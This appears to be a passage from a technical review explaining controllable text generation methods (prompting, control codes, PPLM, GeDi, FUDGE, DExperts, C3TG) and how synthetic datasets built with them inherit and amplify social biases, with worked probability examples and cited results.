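# Controllable text generation for synthetic datasets, and the social biases such datasets inherit

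## How text is generated to order, and what counts as social bias

Controllable text generation is the use of a language model to write text with properties that a person has chosen in advance, called control attributes, such as topic, sentiment, length, style or speaker. Developers use it to build synthetic datasets, which are collections of model-written texts, often with labels, used to train or test another model. They do this when real text is scarce, expensive to annotate or private, as medical notes are. The model that writes the data is called the generator, and the model that learns from it is called the student.

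A request for text always leaves some details open. Someone who asks for a film review specifies the topic, but not the reviewer's gender, age or origin. The generator fills these gaps using patterns in the human writing it learned from, including associations between social groups and jobs, temperaments or places. In this field, social bias means a systematic difference in how a model represents or treats social groups. A synthetic dataset can carry this bias from the generator to the student model trained on it, even if no one requested biased text.

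### Writing one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a list that can run to more than 100,000 entries. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the draw produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product (the vertical bar means "given"):

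p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" nine times as often as "he" in that text, a well-trained model ends up near the same ratio. Post-training then uses instructions, examples and feedback to shift the probabilities towards the kind of answer people want.

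The simplest way to control an attribute of generated text is to state it in the prompt. If the prompt is "write a negative review of a restaurant", the probability of every later token also depends on those words, so the output follows p(text | instruction) instead of p(text). The instruction makes negative reviews far more probable, but the model can still produce a positive one. Other methods put trained code words before the text or change the token probabilities during generation.

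The temperature, a sampling setting, matters a good deal for bias because lowering it amplifies the model's learned preferences without changing the model itself. The sampling program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the model is about to generate a pronoun and gives "she" a probability of 0.7 and "he" 0.3. At T = 0.5 these become 0.49 and 0.09 before rescaling, so "she" now comes up about 84 per cent of the time. As T approaches zero, the program takes the most likely token at every step, and "he" never appears.

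### From a request to a trained student

Suppose a recruitment firm wants a classifier that reads a short biography and names the person's occupation, and suppose it has no real biographies that it may use. Its developers could go through these steps:

1. Specify. They list the occupations, settle on a length and a style, and write an instruction for each occupation.
2. Generate. They send each instruction to the generator many times, normally as separate requests, so that no biography depends on the ones before it.
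3. Filter. They throw out duplicates, broken texts and texts that miss the point, either by rule or with a second model as judge.
4. Label. Here the label costs nothing, because a text written in answer to a request for a nurse already has the label "nurse". In other projects a person or a model has to read each text and assign one.
5. Train the student on the pairs of text and label.
6. Test the student, preferably on biographies that people wrote. A test set from the same generator would share its habits and hide them.

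### What the instruction leaves open

Take a single instruction from that list, "write a short biography of a nurse", and send it 1,000 times. It leaves the nurse's gender open. Let z stand for gender, or for any other unspecified attribute. A basic rule of probability then gives an identity:

p(text | instruction) = Σ_z p(z | instruction) × p(text | z, instruction)

The sign Σ_z means "add up over every value of z". The factor p(z | instruction) is the probability that the subject of a biography written to this instruction has gender z, and p(text | z, instruction) is the probability of a particular wording given that gender and instruction.

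The first token that reveals the subject's gender, usually a first name, also determines it, because no part of the program draws a gender beforehand. Every later token then depends on that name. Suppose that women's names together hold 98 per cent of the probability at that point and men's names hold the other 2 per cent. Ignoring biographies that never reveal a gender, p(woman | instruction) is then 0.98, and the 1,000 requests will yield about 980 women and 20 men, give or take four or five. All 1,000 subjects will be nurses because the instruction fixed the occupation, but the gender split comes only from the model's own p(z | instruction). More requests would not correct the imbalance, since 100,000 of them would yield about 2,000 men, still 2 per cent.

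In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four large models for profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. Each profile had to state a gender, but the models could choose which and were not told to balance the two. With two of the four models, every profile for the typical occupation had the same gender.

A more detailed instruction can correct only one of the identity's two factors. Developers who write the gender into each request replace p(z | instruction) with proportions of their own, such as 500 men and 500 women or shares drawn from a census, but the other factor stays as the model learned it. If the generator tends to describe male nurses as running the ward and female nurses as kind, a dataset with 500 of each will still contain that difference. Controlling more attributes also multiplies the combinations to specify. Two genders, five age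 bands and six ethnic groups already make 60, without counting region, religion or disability.

Filtering can shift the gender split again. Suppose the judge in the third step gives higher scores to biographies that resemble a typical nurse's, and passes 90 per cent of those about women but only 60 per cent of those about men. That leaves 882 of the 980 biographies of women and 12 of the 20 of men, so the men's share drops from 2 per cent to 1.3. The student then trains on a set in which nearly every text labelled "nurse" is about a woman, so the word "she" helps it predict the label.

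### Presence, description and treatment

Researchers use "bias" for several things that need different measurements. Unequal presence is a difference in how often groups appear, as with the 980 women and 20 men, and corresponds to p(z | instruction) in the identity. Unequal description is a difference in what the texts attribute to the people in them, and corresponds to p(text | z, instruction). For example, earlier work reviewed by van der Linden and colleagues found that language models tend to write about women in terms of relationships and looks, and about men as figures of authority.

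Unequal treatment is a difference in what people get from a decision, such as a label, a score or a place on a shortlist. In a well-known demonstration, *Bias in Bios* (2019) used classifiers to predict occupations from biographies, then swapped the gender words in the text and found that some predictions changed. Among biographies of female rappers that one simple word-based classifier got right only after the swap, 14.7 per cent had first been labelled "model". That classifier is now dated, but the same test works on any student model, and it detects the fault that a dataset of mostly female nurses would be likely to produce.

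None of these biases can be measured in a dataset without something to compare it with. Suppose, for a round figure, that nine in ten working nurses are women. A dataset with 980 women among 1,000 nurses then has 20 men where the workforce would have 100. This is bias amplification, a skew larger than the one in the human record. Measured against equal shares, the same dataset is short of 480 men. The proportions chosen for comparison are called the reference distribution. For bias in description, the reference might be the wording of biographies that people wrote, or the wording the generator uses for the other group. For bias in treatment, it is usually the set of decisions on the same texts with the group changed.

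Van der Linden and colleagues adopt three terms from researchers who audited Google's image search. In a reality model, output mirrors real proportions; in a stereotype model, it exaggerates them; and in a balanced model, groups get equal shares. The choice between reality and balance depends on the dataset's purpose and can't be settled by measurement. A planner who wants a student to estimate the make-up of next year's workforce needs texts that reflect the current workforce. A firm that sorts job applications has reason to train the student on as many male nurses as female ones, so that gender carries no information about the label. Van der Linden and colleagues also warn that matching real proportions can make existing inequality look natural. They treat the US labour statistics in their audit as a description, not an ideal.

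Their pay figures show how far the two standards can diverge. Across the occupations for which the statistics allow a comparison, men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women, but three of the four models typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries. Identical salaries meet the standard of equal treatment but are an error by the standard of the world as it is, and a student model trained on such profiles would not learn about the pay gap from them.

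An audit that compares a dataset with official statistics can also measure bias only across the categories those statistics record. The tables that van der Linden and colleagues used record only two genders and do not break them down by race, so the audit could not establish anything about non-binary workers, or about Black women as distinct from Black people and women in general.

### A question whose right answer is "unknown"

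Counting people in a dataset reveals presence, and comparing the words around them reveals description. To find out what a finished model does with its associations, researchers often use multiple-choice questions. The best-known collection is *BBQ* (2021), the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which its authors wrote by hand to cover stereotypes along nine social dimensions relevant to English speakers in the United States. Each item has a short context, a question and three possible answers. An invented item of the same kind would be:

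"A man and a woman were talking outside the operating theatre at the end of a shift. Who was the nurse?" The answer choices are "the man", "the woman" and "unknown".

The context does not contain enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is "unknown". A model that picks the woman has relied on an association rather than the text. A second version of the item adds a sentence that removes the doubt: "The woman had just finished operating, and the man was going back to the ward to change his patients' dressings." The right answer is now "the man", and a model that still picks the woman has followed the stereotype despite the evidence.

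Researchers report accuracy on each version, together with a bias score. *PakBBQ* (2025), an adaptation of the benchmark to Pakistan, gives the usual formulas. For questions with a clear context,

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1

which runs from −1, when every such answer goes against the stereotype, to +1, when every one follows it. For ambiguous questions researchers multiply by the error rate, 1 − accuracy, because a model that correctly answers "unknown" has shown no bias. Suppose a model faces 100 ambiguous questions, answers "unknown" to 60, and gives the stereotyped answer to 30 of the other 40. The ratio gives 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5, and the error rate of 0.4 brings the score down to 0.2. A score of zero is harder to interpret. A model earns it by always answering "unknown", but also by guessing constantly and guessing both ways equally often, which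 is why the accuracy has to stand next to it.

Each ambiguous question concerns a particular pair of people, and the context contains no evidence about which of them is the nurse. The benchmark therefore marks "the woman" wrong, which can seem unfair if nine in ten nurses are women and "the woman" is the more likely answer. But a person who reads job applications should not rely on group averages either. This scoring rule reflects a defensible value judgement, and a model that scores well under it may still write 1,000 biographies that include almost no men. BBQ nevertheless remains a standard benchmark. For example, *MASCRDM* (2026), a paper on detecting compliance risks while a model is in training, reports both accuracies and the bias score.

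### How much now rests on generated text

Bias in generated text matters more when the text is used for pretraining than when it trains one firm's classifier, because everything later built on the pretrained model can inherit that bias. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier project that rephrased two trillion tokens of web text for pretraining. Their own study is the most systematic one on how to do this, and it produced FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens.

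The team had a generator rewrite web pages, trained a new student model with 1.2 billion parameters on each resulting dataset, usually half rewritten and half original text, and averaged the student's scores over 12 benchmarks. They varied the rewriting instruction, the generator, the pages to rewrite and the original text in the mixture. The instruction made the biggest difference. Students scored 15.31 when trained on pages rewritten as mathematical word problems, 14.83 for tables, 14.45 for FAQs and 14.30 for tutorials, compared with 13.77 for the best corpus of ordinary web text. Most older instructions, such as a plain paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia, led to lower scores than ordinary web text.

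Larger generators helped little. With the word-problem instruction, a generator of one billion parameters produced a better student model than one of 27 billion (15.31 against 14.76), though a somewhat larger model did help with one more elaborate instruction. Variety seems to have mattered more than following the instruction closely. Qwen 3 followed the word-problem format almost perfectly, yet 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same ten characters. SmolLM2 followed the format much less closely, and 23 per cent of its supposed maths problems contained no digit, but its texts were more varied and produced better students. The team therefore used the 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2 to generate all of FinePhrase, 1.35 billion texts in about 14,700 GPU-hours. The entire corpus therefore reflects the tendencies of one small model.

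Niklaus and colleagues did not measure social bias. Their 12 benchmarks cover general knowledge, reading, reasoning, everyday language understanding, mathematics and tables. In their ethics statement, they note that they filtered no topics in or out and that the content still follows the distribution of the source pages. This gives some reassurance about who is present in the data, since a rewritten page about a nurse will usually still mention the nurse. But a rewriting instruction does not specify which details to keep. One of the printed samples starts from a page about Paul Revere Williams, the first Black member of the American Institute of Architects. The FAQ and tutorial versions mention both his race and the racism he met, while the table version lists his celebrity clients and mentions neither. One page does not establish a pattern, and the 12 benchmarks do not measure whether such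 omissions fall more heavily on some groups than on others, which would be a form of unequal description.

FinePhrase still needs to be mixed with real web text. With the tutorial format, a student trained on rewritten text alone scored 12.32, compared with 14.30 when web text was included. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several European universities, presents a recipe that uses only synthetic text. Its corpus, SYNTH, has almost 80 billion tokens and is generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The team first collected about 81,000 responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and used them to train smaller auxiliary models, one to write questions about a passage and others to write reasoning and answers. It then ran these models over every passage 100 times. A student with 600 million parameters, trained only on SYNTH and without post-training, scored 42.2 per cent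 on 22 multiple-choice tests. Two otherwise identical students, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents, scored 26.1 and 25.1 per cent after post-training.

The SYNTH team partly solved the problem of unspecified attributes. When they prompted one large model with a rotating set of instructions, the questions fell into a narrow range of phrasings and formats. They therefore replaced p(z | instruction) with proportions set by hand for six attributes: the type of question, its complexity, the kind of user, the language, the style, and whether the question has a straightforward answer. Eighty per cent of the questions have one, and the rest are negative, absurd or ambiguous, so that the student learns to refuse, correct or hedge. The ambiguous questions train something close to the skill that BBQ tests. But the kinds of user are "expert", "professional" and "informal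 reader". Gender, ethnicity and religion are not among the six attributes, so they still depend on the source passage or the auxiliary models' own tendencies.

The authors acknowledge that they chose the articles for their relevance to English-speaking Wikipedia contributors, and that English sources shaped even the fifth of the corpus in other languages. They used an automated annotator to score the texts for safety and integrity, and tested the student models on knowledge, reading, truthfulness and calibration, but they report no test of social bias.

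## Control codes and steered decoding: CTRL, PPLM and later methods

People now usually control generated text by stating the desired attribute in the prompt, but this worked poorly in 2019. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 had only been pretrained, so they continued a prompt instead of following it. Given "write a negative review of a restaurant", GPT-2 might produce another writing exercise. To sample from p(text | attribute), researchers could either train a model that always took the attribute as input or adjust a trained model's probabilities during generation. The second approach requires a way to judge whether a text has the attribute, normally a classifier, which has learned associations of its own.

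### Codes in front of the text

At Salesforce, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a new model from scratch. They used 140 GB of text and put a control code in front of every training sequence to mark its source, such as "Wikipedia", "Books", "Reviews" (for Amazon product reviews) or a Reddit forum. Training then ran as usual, except that every prediction also depended on the code c:

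p(text | c) = p(token 1 | c) × p(token 2 | token 1, c) × …

The control codes required no hand labelling because they came from structure already in the text. Amazon reviews, for instance, come with star ratings, so the rating could serve as a second code. A user typed the codes and the model continued from them. "Reviews Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Reviews Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy case.

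A control code leads the model to generate whatever accompanied that code in the training text. CTRL also uses web addresses as codes, and one example was an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained 2007, Obama and Cameron when it contained 2014, and Trump and May when it contained 2018, although none of these names appeared in the address. The association is useful here, but the same mechanism fills in a reviewer's gender or origin when the code is a star rating.

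Keskar and colleagues acknowledge that CTRL contains the cultural associations of its training sources, and they used those associations to trace text back to the sources. By Bayes' rule, p(c | text) is proportional to p(text | c) × p(c), so they could rank each control code c by its probability given a sentence. For "I don't think women should be allowed to vote", the top three codes were for forums on Christianity, atheism and unpopular opinions. The ranking does not show what the members of those forums believe, since a claim and its rebuttal often appear in the same place.

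Training CTRL, which has 1.63 billion parameters, took two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips, and the team had to choose the codes in advance. The sentiment codes also worked badly outside their own domain. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) had CTRL continue the openings of book chapters in *GeDi*. Annotators rated the results 2.86 out of 5 for positivity with the positive code and 2.90 with the negative one, and about three in ten samples read to them like Amazon reviews. Codes are more practical when a developer fine-tunes an existing model on a narrow collection of text, as in work on synthetic clinical records.

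### Steering by gradient

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, left GPT-2 as it was. Their method, PPLM, starts from Bayes' rule, with a for the attribute and the sign ∝ for "proportional to":

p(text | a) ∝ p(text) × p(a | text)

The language model supplies the first factor and a classifier supplies the second. The classifier can be very small. For sentiment, PPLM used one with about 1,000 parameters per attribute that took GPT-2's internal activations as input, and for topics it used plain word lists.

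Scoring every possible text is out of the question, so PPLM approximates the product by shifting the model's activations as it generates. For each earlier token, the model stores a set of numbers, H, on which all later predictions depend. Before each new token, the program computes the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to H would most increase log p(a | H + ΔH). It then takes a step in that direction:

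ΔH ← ΔH + α × g ÷ ‖g‖^γ

Here α is the step size, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and γ controls how strongly the gradient is normalised. The program repeats this update three to ten times, recalculates the token probabilities from the shifted H and samples a token.

Without a constraint, steering soon produces text that reads badly even though it scores well on the target attribute. PPLM therefore penalizes moving far from GPT-2's original probabilities and samples each token from a weighted blend of the original and shifted probabilities.

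Human annotators judged 11.1 per cent of plain GPT-2's samples to be on the requested topic, against 46.9 per cent with PPLM. Steering with PPLM also raised the share of samples with the requested sentiment from 19.3 to 39.6 per cent. Generating several unsteered samples and keeping the one with the best classifier score did just as well, at 41.5 per cent, because GPT-2 writes negative passages often enough without steering for selection to work. Combining steering and selection raised the share to 73.7 per cent.

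Computing gradients makes PPLM very slow. Krause and colleagues timed a larger GPT-2 at 0.060 seconds per token by itself and 3.116 seconds with PPLM. At those speeds, generating 1,000 biographies of 256 tokens each would take a little over four hours without steering and more than nine days with it.

### Reweighting each token

GeDi and FUDGE avoid this cost by applying Bayes' rule to one token at a time and changing only the output probabilities:

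p(next token | text so far, a) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × p(a | text so far + next token)

Suppose a film review so far reads "The acting was", and only three words can follow. For each word, the classifier estimates how likely the review is to be positive if that word comes next.

| | superb | fine | dreadful | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Classifier score for "positive" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
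| Product | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| New probability | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Product with the score squared | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.003 | 0.345 |
| New probability with the score squared | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 1 |

"Dreadful" drops from 30 per cent to 6 per cent, while "fine" stays ahead of "superb" because it was much more probable under the base model. If the classifier is accurate, the sum of 0.51 is the chance that the review would have been positive without steering.

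Squaring the classifier's score strengthens the steering. Bayes' rule would justify this if two independent classifiers had given the same score, but with one classifier it counts the same evidence twice. Krause and colleagues accept this double counting and raise the score to a power ω greater than one. Yang and Klein (2021) note in *FUDGE* that their method could do something similar, but they leave it out because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

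An ordinary classifier would have to run once for every word in the vocabulary, tens of thousands of times per token. GeDi gets round this with a small language model that Krause and colleagues fine-tuned with two codes in the manner of CTRL, one for the wanted attribute and one for its opposite. One run with each code gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary. If both codes are equally likely beforehand, then

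p(positive | text) = p(text | positive) ÷ [p(text | positive) + p(text | negative)]

In practice the program also adjusts for the length of the text. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, about 60 per cent longer than with the plain model.

Comparing two codes also cancels out what they have in common. The small model had learned sentiment from film reviews, so a word like "cinematic" is probable under both codes and gets no boost. When the model continued book openings by itself with the positive code, annotators thought more than half of its output resembled a film review. When it only guided GPT-2, the share fell to 2 per cent.

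Yang and Klein trained a separate classifier on unfinished texts. They cut each training text off at every possible point and gave each fragment the label of the complete text, so the classifier learned to predict that label from the fragment alone. To save time, it scores only the 200 most likely next tokens. In one test, the program had to complete a couplet with a line of exactly ten syllables that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it could have used "clear", but it generated "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable.

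FUDGE met all the requirements of metre, rhyme and sentence ending in 44 per cent of 154 couplets, while PPLM met them all in none. In a separate test of topic control, FUDGE produced 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. Annotators marked 74 per cent of FUDGE's texts as on topic, compared with 45 per cent of PPLM's.

### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one small language model on text with the desired attribute, the expert, and another on text with the opposite attribute, the anti-expert. During generation, their program adds the difference between the two models' scores to those of the large base model:

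new probabilities = softmax(z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻))

The letters z, z⁺ and z⁻ stand for the raw scores of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert. Softmax converts raw scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength. An equivalent form is easier to compare with GeDi:

new p(token) ∝ p(token) × [p⁺(token) ÷ p⁻(token)]^α

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the odds that the text is positive. The example's classifier scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 correspond to odds of 9, 1.5 and 0.11. An expert and anti-expert with the same information as the classifier would therefore give "superb" a probability of about 0.70 at α = 1 and about 0.93 at α = 2. Liu and colleagues used α = 2 for toxicity and α = 3.2 for sentiment, so their method steers much more strongly than plain reweighting.

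DExperts also worked better than its predecessors. Given neutral prompts, it produced positive continuations 94 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for GeDi, 62 for CTRL, 53 for PPLM and 50 for GPT-2 alone. When the prompts favoured a negative continuation, DExperts produced a positive one only 36 per cent of the time.

Each sentiment model needed about 4,000 film reviews. For toxicity, about 650 comments and three minutes of fine-tuning were enough to match GeDi. Generating each token requires one extra run of each small model, and the text loses some fluency. In the toxicity experiment, perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, rose from 25 to 32. A perplexity of 25 corresponds to choosing among 25 equally likely tokens at each step.

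### How a classifier changes who appears

PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts all rely on a learned model of the attribute, and any social bias in that model carries over into the generated text. Suppose half of a generator's texts are about group A and half are about group B, and a sentiment classifier scores otherwise identical texts 0.6 when they mention A and 0.4 when they mention B. Steering towards "positive" gives A a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and B a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. After rescaling, 60% of the texts are about A and 40% are about B.

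Stronger steering increases the skew. Squaring the score gives a 69/31 mix. An expert and anti-expert with the same bias would also give 69/31 at α = 1, and about 93/7 at α = 3.2, the value Liu and colleagues used for sentiment. Selection can skew the mix even more. If a program writes ten texts and keeps the highest-scoring one, group B appears only when all ten are about B, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

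A developer who checks only the labels would miss this, because every text in the dataset may be correctly labelled positive. Even a perfectly accurate classifier can shift the mix. If 60 per cent of the generator's texts about A and 40 per cent of those about B are positive, keeping only the positive texts again gives a 60/40 split. Fixing the number of texts per group before steering prevents this shift but, as with the nurses' biographies, does not control how the texts describe each group.

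Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, predicted this effect for sentiment. They cited earlier evidence that sentiment datasets are often biased against certain racial groups, and reasoned that controlling sentiment would also change which races a model writes about. Their experiments tested detoxification, which aims to steer a model away from insults, threats and slurs.

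### Detoxification and minority groups

In the original PPLM experiments, steering away from toxicity may have worked less well for some groups than for others. Dathathri and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with the name of a group and counted toxic continuations. With steering, the toxic share fell from 10 to 6 per cent for "Asians" and from 12 to 4 for "Jews", but rose from 8 to 10 for "Blacks". Differences this small may be noise. The effect was much larger on prompts adversarially optimised to produce racist text, where PPLM cut toxicity from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent.

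Xu and colleagues tested detoxification with PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text, and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten samples. For every method except the filter, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, they measured the model's perplexity on real, non-toxic tweets. A large increase means the model handles that kind of language worse than before. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority identity with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

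They also used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in White-aligned English and one in African-American English. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times higher on the African-American English versions. As they increased GeDi's exponent ω, the ratio rose to about 400. That figure comes from very strong steering, and for their main comparison they had to reduce ω from its default of 30 to 0.3 because perplexity was otherwise close to infinite. But the gap widened with steering strength for every technique they varied. Crowdworkers also compared generated continuations of 100 half-tweets and found that detoxified models strayed off topic more when the prompt was in African-American English.

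The paper traces the problem to the training labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English well often mistake it for toxic language. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so words that name them appear disproportionately often in toxic comments. A classifier trained on such data learns to associate both the dialect and these words with toxicity, and the steering then moves the text away from them.

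Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), using a different, 1.4-billion-parameter model. They compared PPLM with filtering the training data and filtering the output. The unmodified model produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 44 per cent of non-toxic prompts. PPLM reduced this to 25 per cent, the strictest training filter to 17 per cent and the output filter to 5 per cent. Human raters confirmed that the text had become less toxic on average.

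Detoxification also made the models worse at modelling text in general, and the loss was larger for text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. The strictest training filter helps to explain this. It removed every document with a toxicity score above 0.05, which was 78 per cent of the original collection, although only 0.6 per cent of documents scored 0.5 or more. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the remaining high toxicity scores, as one would expect when real toxicity becomes rare and false alarms make up more of what the classifier flags.

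Researchers who build these methods have responded in different ways. Xu and colleagues recommend better annotation and training methods that cope with biased labels, but admit that better labels would cost more and that the training methods were far from perfect. Liu and colleagues, whose paper appeared a month later and shares an author with theirs, concede that no language model can be free of social bias. They trained their expert model on non-toxic comments from the same kind of site as the toxic ones, so that contrasting the two sets cancels whatever they share. This doesn't cancel a group name that is more common in the toxic set, and both teams trained on the same collection of labelled comments. Yang and Klein defend the wider research programme by arguing that control methods can also reduce harmful biases in a pretrained model. The DeepMind results support both sides, since toxicity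 fell but minority groups lost coverage.

For someone building a dataset, losing harmless text about minorities matters as much as removing abuse. A student model trained on few ordinary sentences containing the word "Muslim" is unlikely to learn that the word itself is not an insult.

### Several attributes at once

Most datasets need more than one control attribute. FUDGE multiplies the classifiers' scores, which is correct if the attributes are independent given the text so far. If the "positive" and "polite" classifiers respond to the same words, multiplying their scores has much the same effect as squaring one of them. If both classifiers also favour group A by 0.6 to 0.4, the mix again shifts to 69/31, even though neither score is raised to a power.

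The standard training datasets make this kind of overlap likely. *A Lightweight Multi Aspect Controlled Text Generation Solution For Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines three of them: IMDB film reviews for sentiment, AG News for topic, and a collection of comments for toxicity. Each dataset labels only one of these attributes. Many negative film reviews are sarcastic or insulting, for example, so a model trained on them can learn that negative text should also be toxic.

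The team fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on all three datasets and asked it for texts with every combination of attributes. It got the sentiment right in 98.9 per cent of texts, the topic in 41.9 per cent and the toxicity in 51.4 per cent, but all three in only 22.1 per cent. The team then calculated the mutual information between the attributes of the output, which is zero when knowing one attribute reveals nothing about the others. The requests combined the attributes evenly, so the mutual information should have been close to zero, but it was 0.508. The strongest link was between sentiment and toxicity.

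They used GPT-3.5 to weaken these links by adding the missing labels, writing more specific ones ("disappointed" for "negative") and rewriting sentences from one dataset to fit an attribute from another. Accuracy on all three attributes rose to 47.6 per cent and mutual information fell to 0.280. Sentiment accuracy dropped to 77.8 per cent, so the earlier near-perfect score had come partly from sacrificing accuracy on the other attributes. They did not examine social groups, but mutual information could also show whether sentiment in a synthetic dataset depends on who the text is about.

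Li, Yang and colleagues, in *C3TG*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tackle attributes that conflict outright. Their system covers 17 categories of emotion, style, tone and topic, and users give each one a target strength, such as 0.9 for joy. In the first stage, a separately fine-tuned copy of the Llama 2 model for each attribute i supplies token probabilities Qᵢ, and the program combines them as a weighted geometric mean:

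p(token) ∝ Q₁(token)^(λ₁/Λ) × Q₂(token)^(λ₂/Λ) × …

Each λ is the weight given to one attribute, and Λ is the sum of the weights. Suppose a joy model gives "laughed", "waited" and "trembled" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a fear model gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31. The most likely word is "waited", which expresses neither emotion.

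The second stage is meant to repair such compromises. Small classifiers measure how far the text is from each target, and another copy of Llama 2 turns the differences into written instructions, such as to add humour and keep the theme of courage. The model rewrites the text up to three times. The program adds a penalty when a rewrite changes attributes it was meant to preserve. Without that penalty, accuracy on ROCStories, a set of short everyday stories, fell from 90.4 to 78.5 per cent.

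| Method | Accuracy on ROCStories (%) | Accuracy on WritingPrompts (%) | Average error when joy and fear conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 32.4 | 29.7 | not tested |
| Model Arithmetic | 87.5 | 84.2 | 0.27 |
| Plain prompting | 89.5 | 80.0 | 0.19 |
| C3TG, first stage only | 65.2 | 62.2 | not tested |
| C3TG, both stages | 90.4 | 85.6 | 0.08 |

Model Arithmetic, from 2024, adds and subtracts the scores of several models, much as DExperts does. On ordinary requests from ROCStories, C3TG's accuracy is less than one percentage point higher than a plain prompt's. Human judges rated the two almost equally on whether the text had the requested attributes (4.74 and 4.73 out of 5), but found C3TG more fluent. C3TG's accuracy may be overstated, because classifiers measure it and the method's second stage optimizes classifier scores.

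### When decoding methods still beat instructions

Instructions are now the usual form of control, even for a corpus as large as FinePhrase. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists both prompting and steered decoding as ways to control a model without retraining it. The C3TG results suggest why developers prefer prompting, which beat PPLM by more than 50 percentage points. Prompting also needs no classifier or extra model. There is little reason to use a more complicated method for a dataset that varies only in topic and sentiment.

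Steering during generation has a clearer advantage when attributes conflict or need an exact strength. A prompt can ask for "slightly fearful but very joyful" text, but it has no setting to adjust if the result is too fearful. With targets of 0.7 for fear and 1.0 for joy, C3TG's average error was less than half that of a plain prompt, and it changed untargeted attributes less (0.16 against 0.25). Part of this improvement comes from C3TG's rewriting stage, which itself uses instructions. Model Arithmetic, which relies on decoding alone, did worse than the prompt on this test but better on WritingPrompts, a set of longer and more varied stories.

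Steering is also useful for models without post-training, which follow instructions poorly. *UniDetox* (2025) tested a safety instruction placed before the prompt. The instruction reduced toxicity slightly in OPT-6.7B, failed on Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B, and made the output much less varied. DExperts was not a dependable substitute because its results differed between models. Fine-tuning each model on a small set of detoxifying text generated with GPT-2 XL worked best.

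Some attributes are easier to show with examples than to describe. An organisation with its own definition of harmful language may have a few hundred labelled comments but no concise rule that covers them. Liu and colleagues' experiment with 650 comments suggests that a set of that size is enough to train an anti-expert. The organisation would also need the generator's token probabilities, which a service that returns only finished text does not provide. It would have to check whether the comments name some groups more often than others, for the reasons Xu and colleagues found.

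Steering with instructions removes the external classifier, but not the learned associations. Xu and colleagues expected prompts and control codes to show the same kind of bias, because a generator learns its own link between "positive" and the people it writes about. The word "positive" in an instruction can therefore change p(z | instruction), the share of each group in the output, just as a classifier can. *Text Generation*, a review of 257 papers by Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), still lists bias among nine open problems in the field. A developer can test for this shift by generating the same dataset with and without the sentiment instruction and comparing how often each group appears. This test is especially relevant for datasets that a model writes entirely from prompts, where no real text limits who appears.

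## Topic and sentiment datasets written by prompt: ZeroGen and AttrPrompt

The simplest way to build a labelled dataset by prompting is to name a class, collect the generated text and use the class as its label, as in the recruitment firm's example. Researchers call this class-conditional prompting. It suits topic and sentiment because a few words are enough to describe the class. The generator draws everything else, such as the film under review or the country in the news, from its own p(z | instruction).

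### ZeroGen's film reviews

Earlier teams usually fine-tuned the generator on human-labelled examples before it wrote any data. *ZeroGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022) skipped that step. To make a film review, the program chose "positive" or "negative" with equal probability and inserted the word into a prompt such as "The movie review in positive sentiment is:", followed by an opening quotation mark. GPT-2 then wrote a review, ending the sample with a closing quotation mark, and the program stored the review with its label. The team trained a small student model on 200,000 samples. The samples they set aside for choosing the best version of the student were also synthetic.

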